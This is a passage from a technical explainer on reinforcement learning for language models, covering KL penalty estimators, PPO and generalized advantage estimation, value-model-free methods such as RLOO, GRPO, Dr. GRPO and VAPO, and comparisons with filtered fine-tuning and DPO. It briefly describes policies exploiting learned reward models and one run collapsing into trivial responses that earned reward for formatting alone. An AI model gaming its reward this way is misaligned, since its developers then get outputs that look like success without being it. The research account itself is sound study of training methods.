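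An accurate estimate can still give an inaccurate gradient. Programs can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared both placements for $K_1$ and $K_3$ in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with a verifiable reward, using samples from the current policy. The table shows their results alongside the average gradient for the two-token example, where the only parameter is the log-odds of the first token and the correct gradient is 0.097.

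| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.097 | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.100 | Stable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.003 | Partial or complete collapse |

$K_1$ in the loss adds noise but, on average, doesn't pull the policy towards the reference model. $K_3$ in the reward has the wrong sign here, so it slightly rewards the policy for drifting away. $K_3$ in the loss works because its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, at each token. The two divergences nearly agree while the policy is close to the reference model, but they differ more as it moves away. If the policy gave the first token a probability of 0.95, this gradient would be 0.45 instead of the correct 0.14.

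Of the two stable versions, $K_1$ in the reward did better than $K_3$ in the loss. With $\beta=0.05$, its relative gains over $K_3$ averaged 6% on math and 19% on questions from other sciences for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

For a single sampled action, $K_2$ in the loss has the same gradient as $K_1$ in the reward, so its gradient is also correct on average. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found $K_2$ the most stable of the three for diffusion language models, which do not write text strictly from left to right.

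### Runs that drop the penalty

Many runs with verifiable rewards use $\beta = 0$, including the GSM8K runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. A program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, so one of the two main reasons for the penalty no longer applies. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory that a reference model would take up.

The penalty can also limit what the policy learns. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$ and a correct answer earns 1, the closed form gives the optimal policy a success rate of

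$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the success rate rises to 96% on a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, but only to 2% on one that it solves once in a million. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, smaller values of $\beta$ also gave higher scores.

Even a very small penalty changes which policies are optimal. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct solutions, but at $\beta=0$ a policy that always writes the same correct solution is just as good. A penalty may also stabilize training on samples from older policies. Shah and colleagues tested lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates with $\beta=0.005$, and both stable versions of the penalty stabilized runs that were unstable without one.

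Practice does not seem to be uniform in 2026. Lambert, whose account of training recipes includes models from the middle of that year, still describes the KL penalty as the most common change to the RL objective. His summaries of Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 give the order of their training stages but not the strength of any penalty, so they do not show whether the largest reasoning runs keep the KL penalty.

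## The policy update, with and without a value model

Once the reward and the penalty are fixed, an algorithm uses them to update the policy's parameters. PPO came to RLHF from work on robotics and video games. Most newer algorithms for language models keep PPO's clipping but drop its value model.

### PPO in standard RL

REINFORCE takes one step on each batch of rollouts and then discards the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take many steps per batch, but doing this with the plain policy gradient often changed the policy so much that it stopped working. PPO repeats the following loop:

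1. Several copies of the current policy act in parallel for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The value model predicts the return from each state visited, and the program computes an advantage for each action.
3. The program goes through the batch several times in small portions, called minibatches. Each step adjusts the policy to raise the clipped objective and the value model to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
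4. The updated policy collects the next batch.

The clipped objective is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, $w_t$ is the importance ratio and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. At the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as that of REINFORCE with advantages. If an action has a positive advantage, its sample stops contributing to the gradient once the action has become more than 20% likelier. If the advantage is negative, this happens once the action has become more than 20% less likely. The minimum leaves the gradient in place when the policy has moved the wrong way, for example when a bad action has become likelier, so that later steps can correct it.

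Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, it was −0.39, mainly because the policy for one task ended up far worse than random. The policy network had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so adding a second network of that size to estimate values took almost no extra memory or computation.

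### PPO on a language model

With a language model as the policy, one round of PPO looks like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the log-probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores the complete responses, and the program charges the KL penalty at each token.
3. The value model reads each response and predicts a value at every token, from which the program computes token advantages.
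4. The program takes clipped steps, with a separate importance ratio for each token.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical configuration, used as a baseline for math training with verifiable rewards. Each batch had 8,192 prompts with one response each, and each minibatch had 512, so one pass through the batch took 16 steps.

#### Generalized advantage estimation

The third step usually relies on generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the temporal-difference error, the amount by which one step changed the expected return, and adds up these errors with declining weights:

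$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights decline. For text, $\gamma$ is 1 and, leaving the KL penalty aside, the only reward is the final score $R$. If $n$ tokens remain, including the current one, the sum simplifies to

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{n-1}R-V(s_t)$$

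The advantage is therefore a weighted average of later predictions and the actual reward, minus the current prediction. With $\lambda=1$ the later predictions drop out, which leaves $R-V(s_t)$. With $\lambda=0$ the average is just the prediction after the next token.

Bootstrapping, which uses later predictions in place of the actual outcome, reduces noise but passes on the value model's errors. In the earlier two-token example, where only "ab" earns a reward, the correct values are 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after "a" and 0 after "b". Suppose the value model predicts 0.3 everywhere. With $\lambda=0$, the first token's advantage is always 0, so the policy never learns to start with "a". With $\lambda=1$, starting with "a" has an advantage of +0.7 or −0.3, depending on the second token. These average to the correct +0.2, but individual updates are noisier.

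### Why the value model is a burden

For a language model, the value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so training and running it takes a great deal of computation and memory.

The value model is also hard to train. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) attributes this to the reward arriving only at the last token. The value model has to use one number per response to estimate how promising the text was at each of hundreds or thousands of positions.

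Yue and colleagues describe two further problems in long responses. Developers usually initialize the value model from the reward model, which learned to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Its initial predictions are therefore too low, and tokens get positive advantages whether or not they helped. The usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$ makes this worse. For a token 100 positions before the end, the actual reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, so the advantage consists almost entirely of the value model's faulty predictions.

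### Back to REINFORCE

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer, et al., 2024) argued that RLHF hardly needs a value model. PPO bootstraps from a value model, which reduces variance but adds some bias. This helps when a policy starts at random and its gradients are very noisy. A pretrained policy, however, concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position. For a choice between two tokens, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when both are equally likely but about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Most tokens in fluent text therefore add little noise, so bootstrapping helps less.

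They tested this by changing one part of PPO at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward. Reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$ across four values from $0$ to $1$. Clipping affected fewer than 5% of the terms in the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm.

They then compared whole algorithms. The simplest was REINFORCE with the whole response as one action and the running average of all past rewards as the baseline. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) improves the baseline by sampling $k$ responses to each prompt and comparing each one with the average of the others:

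$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

The baseline estimates the value of the prompt directly, without a value model. It doesn't include the response's own reward, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The experiments covered Reddit summaries and dialogue from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For each combination of dataset and starting model, all the RL methods used the same reward model. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, compared each method's outputs with the reference responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

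| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value model, $\lambda=1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

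Replacing the value model with a running average made almost no difference to the summaries and slightly improved dialogue. The larger gains came from dropping PPO's bootstrapping and clipping, and from sampling several responses per prompt, though the extra sampling means generating more text.

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO on Llama probably overstates PPO's weakness. PPO's responses there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests the PPO run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't study over-optimization or check the results with people. Even so, their main conclusion has held up in practice. Yang and colleagues find in their 2026 survey that policy gradients without a value model dominate the training of language models.

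The finding about clipping has held up less well. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Only about 1% of ratios reached the clipping limits, but when the model was trained with a plain policy gradient and no clipping, it ended up writing trivial responses that earned a reward for correct formatting. Training with RLOO and GRPO, which did use clipping, also collapsed partway through. PPO's objective does not limit the ratio when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely, so a few such tokens can dominate an update. Capping the ratio at 3 in these cases kept GRPO stable.

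The two results need not conflict, because Ahmadian and colleagues trained on short texts with a KL penalty, which also restrains the policy. Clipping is still debated, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) again proposes dropping it.

### GRPO and a group of four

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became the best-known algorithm without a value model after DeepSeek used it for R1. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage:

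$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The rest of GRPO's update resembles PPO's, with a clipped importance ratio for each token. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with a learned reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Suppose a model answers one math problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875}\approx0.433$.

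| | Correct response | Each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO advantage | $1-0=1$ | $0-\tfrac13\approx-0.33$ |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage | $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ | $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$ |

Subtracting the mean reward of the whole group of $G$ responses gives $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, or three quarters of it when $G = 4$, because the mean includes the response's own reward. This shrinks the expected gradient by the same factor but does not change its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

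If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Such groups are common on hard problems. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, filters out prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong during training.

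The graded scores of a learned reward model avoid this problem, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 yield almost the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, although a gap of 0.01 between reward-model scores may be noise.

Other algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All*, ReMax subtracts the reward of the response the policy generates by always picking the most likely token, while REINFORCE++ normalizes over the whole batch instead of one prompt's group. REINFORCE++ can therefore work with a single response per prompt.

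### Biases from length and difficulty

GRPO's loss averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first average biases the update. The correct policy gradient is a sum over tokens, and dividing that sum by the response's length makes each token in a long response count for less.

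Suppose one wrong answer in the group of four has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token's share is −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours the short ones because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same two effects: GRPO favours shorter responses when it trains only on correct ones, and longer responses when it trains only on incorrect ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) compares GRPO with filtered fine-tuning, a supervised method, and finds a similar bias in the supervised method when its training data includes incorrect responses.

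DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during RL, and many observers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the bias in the loss may explain some of the growth. They also found the division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that it comes from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

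Their correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and leaves out the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH problems with a verifiable reward. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward levelled off, while with Dr. GRPO the growth slowed and incorrect answers on the test problems were much shorter. Dr. GRPO saved tokens, but its accuracy was similar to GRPO's.

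Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also removes a bias toward very hard and very easy prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.33 when one in eight is, so relative to the first prompt, GRPO gives the second about 1.5 times the weight that the plain policy gradient would. For large groups, GRPO without the length division raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate $p$.

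In GRPO, the root-mean-square advantage is 1 in every mixed group, so very easy and very hard prompts get the same weight as prompts with even odds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages, but this is true only of the rarer outcome. Some developers might prefer the equal weighting, since it keeps effort on problems that the model rarely solves. The length bias is harder to defend, because it depends on the length of a wrong answer and not on anything the developer wants.

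### The case for keeping a value model

Algorithms without a value model give every token in a response the same credit or blame, as the response advantage did for "aa" in the two-token example. Suppose a proof is sound for 900 tokens and then divides by zero. A good value model's prediction would stay steady until the mistake and drop sharply there, so the penalty would fall mostly on the tokens that caused the failure. The value model could also apply what it has learned from one problem to similar ones, whereas a group average has to be computed from scratch for each prompt.

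Yue and colleagues set out to make this work for long chains of reasoning. Their method, VAPO, makes seven changes to PPO, of which three concern the value model and the advantages:

- The value model first trains on complete responses from a fixed policy, until its predictions are reasonably accurate. Policy updates begin only after that.
- The value model always learns from the actual final reward ($\lambda=1$), while the policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, traces this separation and the pretraining to VC-PPO, an earlier method.
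- The policy's $\lambda$ depends on the length $l$ of the response: $\lambda=1-1/(0.05\,l)$. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000.

The other changes raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, weight all tokens in a batch equally, add a loss for imitating correct answers, and sample 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192. The higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens increase more. With a limit of 1.2, a sample stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, whereas a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100%.

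Qwen2.5-32B was trained with verifiable rewards and tested on the 2024 AIME, a US math competition. The scores are percentages averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported it | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the value model | 11 |
| VAPO without the separate $\lambda$ for the value model | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
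| VAPO without the wider clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling per prompt | 55 |

Ordinary PPO failed because the value model collapsed, after which the policy stopped reasoning and answered immediately. Three runs of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61, so its lead over DAPO is unlikely to be due to chance. The value model may not explain the whole lead, because VAPO also imitates correct answers and DAPO does not. Without this imitation, VAPO's lead shrinks from 10 points to 4.

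VAPO depends heavily on accurate value predictions. Its formula for $\lambda$ gives the advantage an effective horizon of about 5% of the response's length. For the first token of a 1,000-token response, the reward has a weight of about $0.98^{999}$, or two in a billion, so that token's advantage comes almost entirely from the value model. This fits the drop from 60 to 11 when the value model starts untrained. Ahmadian and colleagues found that any bootstrapping hurt, but they used an ordinary value model and much shorter responses.

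There is also evidence that a value model does not always help. Yue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trains a value model but uses $\lambda=1$, did only about as well as GRPO and DAPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, describes value function accuracy and credit assignment as open problems even for VAPO.

Value models were still the exception in June 2026, when Yang and colleagues published their survey. The argument for them is strongest for long tasks, because a single score gives the least information about individual steps in those tasks. Sampling a whole group of attempts can also be impractical, for example when an agent works with tools for hours.

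### Standard tools that RLHF rarely uses

Yang and colleagues also list well-established RL methods that researchers have hardly tried on language models, including those based on learned action values and off-policy training with a value model. They present these as methods to consider, without calling their neglect a mistake. There are plausible reasons why several of them fit text poorly.

Deep Q-learning uses experience replay, which means it keeps a large store of past experience and trains on random samples from it. PPO reuses each batch for a few steps, but after many updates the probability ratios for whole responses become extreme, and the old responses are a poor guide to what the model would write now. RLHF systems often train on slightly older samples, which requires additional corrections, but they rarely keep a large replay store.

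Q-learning estimates the return from every possible action in a state and picks the best. For text, it would need an estimate for each of perhaps 128,000 tokens at each position, all learned from one final score passed back through a long chain of bootstrapped predictions. A pretrained model already supplies a probability for every token, which is more useful, and policy gradients can adjust these probabilities directly. Favoring the single best action, as Q-learning does, would also reduce the variety that the KL penalty protects.

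Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. In a game with few rewards, this can lead it to new rooms or levels. In text, almost every long prefix is new, so a bonus based on a simple count of visits would reward gibberish as much as a new idea. With a learned reward model, the bonus would also push the policy towards responses whose scores are least reliable, while the KL penalty does the opposite. Developers instead rely on random sampling, several attempts per prompt and sometimes an entropy bonus, which PPO's original objective included as an option.

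## What the reinforcement learning step adds over supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a good response. GRPO does the same for correct responses, because it gives all their tokens an equal positive advantage, and it lowers the probability of the tokens in incorrect ones. *RL in Name Only* concludes that GRPO, as developers apply it to language models, is little more than supervised fine-tuning on text the model wrote itself.

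### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

In filtered iterative fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. The updated model then writes the next batch. *RL in Name Only* argues that GRPO resembles this method because of two assumptions: the state contains only the prompt and the model's own past tokens, and the final reward is spread evenly over all tokens. Together, these assumptions turn the MDP into a contextual bandit.

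For a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the derivation has six steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty from GRPO's objective.
2. Assume that every importance ratio $w_{i,t}$ stays inside the clipping range, so that clipping has no effect.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in a response.
4. Split the group into correct responses, which share a positive advantage $A^+$, and incorrect ones, which share a negative advantage $A^-$.
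5. Differentiate. For a group of $G$ responses, the gradient is the expected value of

$$\frac1G\left[A^+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t w_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})+A^-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{incorrect}}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t w_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})\right]$$

6. Replace $A^+$ and $A^-$ with constants. The first sum is then fine-tuning on correct responses, and the second is the same with the sign reversed.

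The first five steps only rewrite GRPO under stated assumptions, but the sixth changes the algorithm. If a share $p$ of the answers in a group is correct, GRPO gives correct answers a weight of $A^+=\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and incorrect ones $A^-=-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which gives the earlier 1.73 and −0.58 for one correct answer in four. The filtered method uses 0.5 and −0.5 for every group, and experiments are needed to tell whether this difference matters.

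### How close the results are

The experiments in *RL in Name Only* used verifiable rewards and five responses per prompt. The filtered method kept GRPO's importance ratios and clipping, and skipped groups in which all responses were correct or all were wrong. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target number. The table shows accuracy in percent.

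| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Filtered, correct and incorrect responses | Filtered, correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.3 | 92.1 | 91.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown | < 0.1 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | < 0.1 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | < 0.1 | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |

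PPO, which uses a value model, reached 91.8% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B. With about 1,000 test problems, differences of under one point could easily be due to chance. The 5.5-point gap on Countdown is larger than the choice of test problems would normally produce, but the tables give only one score per method, so it is hard to tell how much repeated runs would vary.

The GSM8K results may be weak evidence about reasoning. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.07% before training, 82.4% after GRPO and 83.7% after filtered fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* had reported 82.9% for its instruction-tuned model before any RL, so the training here probably taught the model little more than the answer format that the checker expected, which almost any method can teach.

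The two methods also produced different results on one test of transfer. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.8% on harder MATH problems before training. After training on GSM8K, it scored 34.0% with GRPO and 49.4% with the filtered method. That 15-point gap is large for two supposedly equivalent algorithms, though *RL in Name Only* describes the filtered method as slightly better.

### The same update as a policy gradient

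REINFORCE would use weights of 0.5 and −0.5 with a reward of 1 or 0 and a constant baseline of 0.5. Doubling these weights gives rewards of plus and minus one and changes only the step size. Setting aside the division by length, the average update from fresh samples is therefore $\nabla_\theta p$, the gradient of the model's success rate on the prompt. Skipping the uniform groups shrinks this average by at most half and doesn't change its direction. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the two methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each prompt.

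Even fine-tuning on correct responses alone is REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. Training on incorrect responses alone uses rewards of 0 and −1 instead. Its gradient has the same direction on average but is much noisier when nearly every response is wrong, because lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. This noise may be why training on incorrect responses alone scored 0% on Countdown with both Qwen2.5 models.

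One can describe GRPO as either a kind of fine-tuning or a policy gradient method. Ordinary supervised training uses a fixed dataset, but in GRPO each update changes the text that the model will learn from next, and the reward determines whether that text becomes more or less likely.

The argument does show that GRPO never identifies which tokens contributed to the reward. This is because GRPO spreads the reward evenly across a response's tokens, not because it defines states as past tokens. PPO with a value model defines states the same way but does not spread credit evenly. Splitting responses into correct and incorrect also requires a binary reward. A reward model gives graded scores, so each response has its own weight and there is no natural cutoff for filtering.

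*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar sceptical conclusion from the models' parameters. It finds that RL and supervised training change the structure of the weight matrices in much the same way, and infers that the two are effectively equivalent. This is weaker evidence, because models with similar structural changes can still behave differently.

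### Fixed samples and fresh samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is closer to ordinary supervised training. The starting model writes all the responses in advance, a program discards the incorrect ones, and the model trains on the rest. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared this with GRPO using the same prompts and checker. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and then report a result such as their count or sum. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 prompts that it could sometimes solve. The table shows each method's accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs.

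| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling with 27 trial runs and did not tune GRPO, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gap. GRPO drew more samples in this comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other prompt sets where both methods drew the same number of samples.

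Sampling again from the updated model before the second and third rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The rest could come from GRPO sampling from the current model at each of 300 steps, or from its use of failed responses. Rejection sampling also keeps few responses to hard prompts, because the model rarely solves them. In one set, hard prompts made up a third of the prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 responses that passed the filter. The experiment does not separate these causes.

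GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. The success rate of a single random attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the prompts. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model before GRPO solved 98%, slightly more than the trained models. This fits *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which describes RL as redistributing probability among responses that the pretrained model could already produce.

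A correct reward was essential. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with rewards for format alone, though each figure comes from a single run. *RL in Name Only* suggests that random rewards have helped some Qwen models because training does not need exact advantages. But random rewards also randomize the signs of the advantages, and the filtered method needs the correct signs.

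These results come from one artificial task and one model. On problems larger than those in training, the GRPO-trained model's responses hit the length limit too often for a fair comparison.

### Karpathy's objection

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that *RLHF is just barely RL*. His example was AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing for a reward that measured exactly what its designers wanted, which was to win the game. Training it by RLHF would have meant asking people which of two board positions they preferred, then training a reward model on their answers. Karpathy argued that this reward model would be "just a vibe check" and that the policy would soon learn to exploit it.

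This objection concerns the reward and would apply to any update algorithm. An AlphaGo trained on people's opinions of board positions could use the same policy gradient as the real one. The objection is also largely independent of the argument in *RL in Name Only*. For example, GRPO on math problems has the objective reward Karpathy asked for but spreads it evenly over tokens, while PPO with a reward model and a value model assigns credit to individual tokens but optimizes a proxy.

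Karpathy acknowledged that summarizing an article has no obvious objective reward. He also wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. RL with verifiable rewards has since spread through mathematics and programming, but those are the domains where answers are easiest to check. Karpathy later came to doubt RL for language models in general, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

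### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

Comparing RLHF with DPO directly tests what the RL stage adds. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO beat DPO on all three tasks, but PPO beat it on only one.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that any advantage for the two-stage method is puzzling, because neither stage can add information about what people prefer. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and that model, rather than a person, scores the policy's new responses.

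Under ideal conditions, RL on a learned reward model and DPO provably produce the same policy. Suppose people prefer response A to B 80% of the time, the reference model gives both the same probability, and $\beta=1$. The reward model learns a reward difference of $\ln 4\approx1.39$, and RL with the KL penalty then makes A four times as likely as B. DPO fits the log-ratios to the same 80% and gives the same four-to-one odds.

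The theorem requires that the reward model and the policy's log-ratios can represent the same set of reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum. Both methods then maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, and RL only converts the maximum-likelihood reward into the policy that DPO would have found. The comparisons need not cover every response. If they leave some rewards undetermined, many policies are optimal. The theorem still guarantees that both methods have the same set of optimal policies, but two actual runs may end at different ones.

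Sampling from the policy helps only if something distinguishes the good samples from the bad. SPIN, a fine-tuning method, trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own samples. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, because it treats all the model's own samples as if they had the same reward.

#### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on summaries of Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the same DPO loss. Because both methods use this loss, the experiment separates the effect of the reward model and fresh samples from that of using a policy-gradient algorithm. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o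 chose each model's summaries over human-written ones, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training performed better at both sizes, contrary to the theorem. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because offline DPO and online DPO from the supervised model took the same number of steps. A bias in GPT-4o doesn't fully explain it either, because a round of online training also improved the offline policy's score on the penalized likelihood that both methods are meant to optimize.

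The experiments gave little support to several other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples don't help just by making optimization easier. Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from a single model's responses, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on reward models gaining more than policies do from varied data. Regularization is also an unlikely explanation, because both methods used the same form of it. The reward models ranked new responses better than the policies' log-probabilities did, but they were also more accurate on held-out human comparisons like those in training. This leaves open why they learned more from the same data.

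### Whether judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is a simpler function than the policy, so a network needs fewer comparisons to learn it. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to give the right direction at every junction. DPO's log-ratio for a token likewise has to reflect the value of everything that could follow, whereas a reward model scores the finished response. The RL stage then turns the simple reward into a policy, which is the hard computation. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

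The idea fits their finding that a much smaller reward model chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy. It also predicts that online training should lose its advantage where judging is no easier than writing. They tested this in two ways:

- With summaries of only two words, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO 21.9%.
- With ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures overlap with a human summary that the model can't see, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

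Both results match the prediction, but neither excludes other explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. A reward model that has to predict the contents of a hidden summary may also be inaccurate, which would make online training fail whether or not the hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, but it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points over the range tested.

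#### A counterexample

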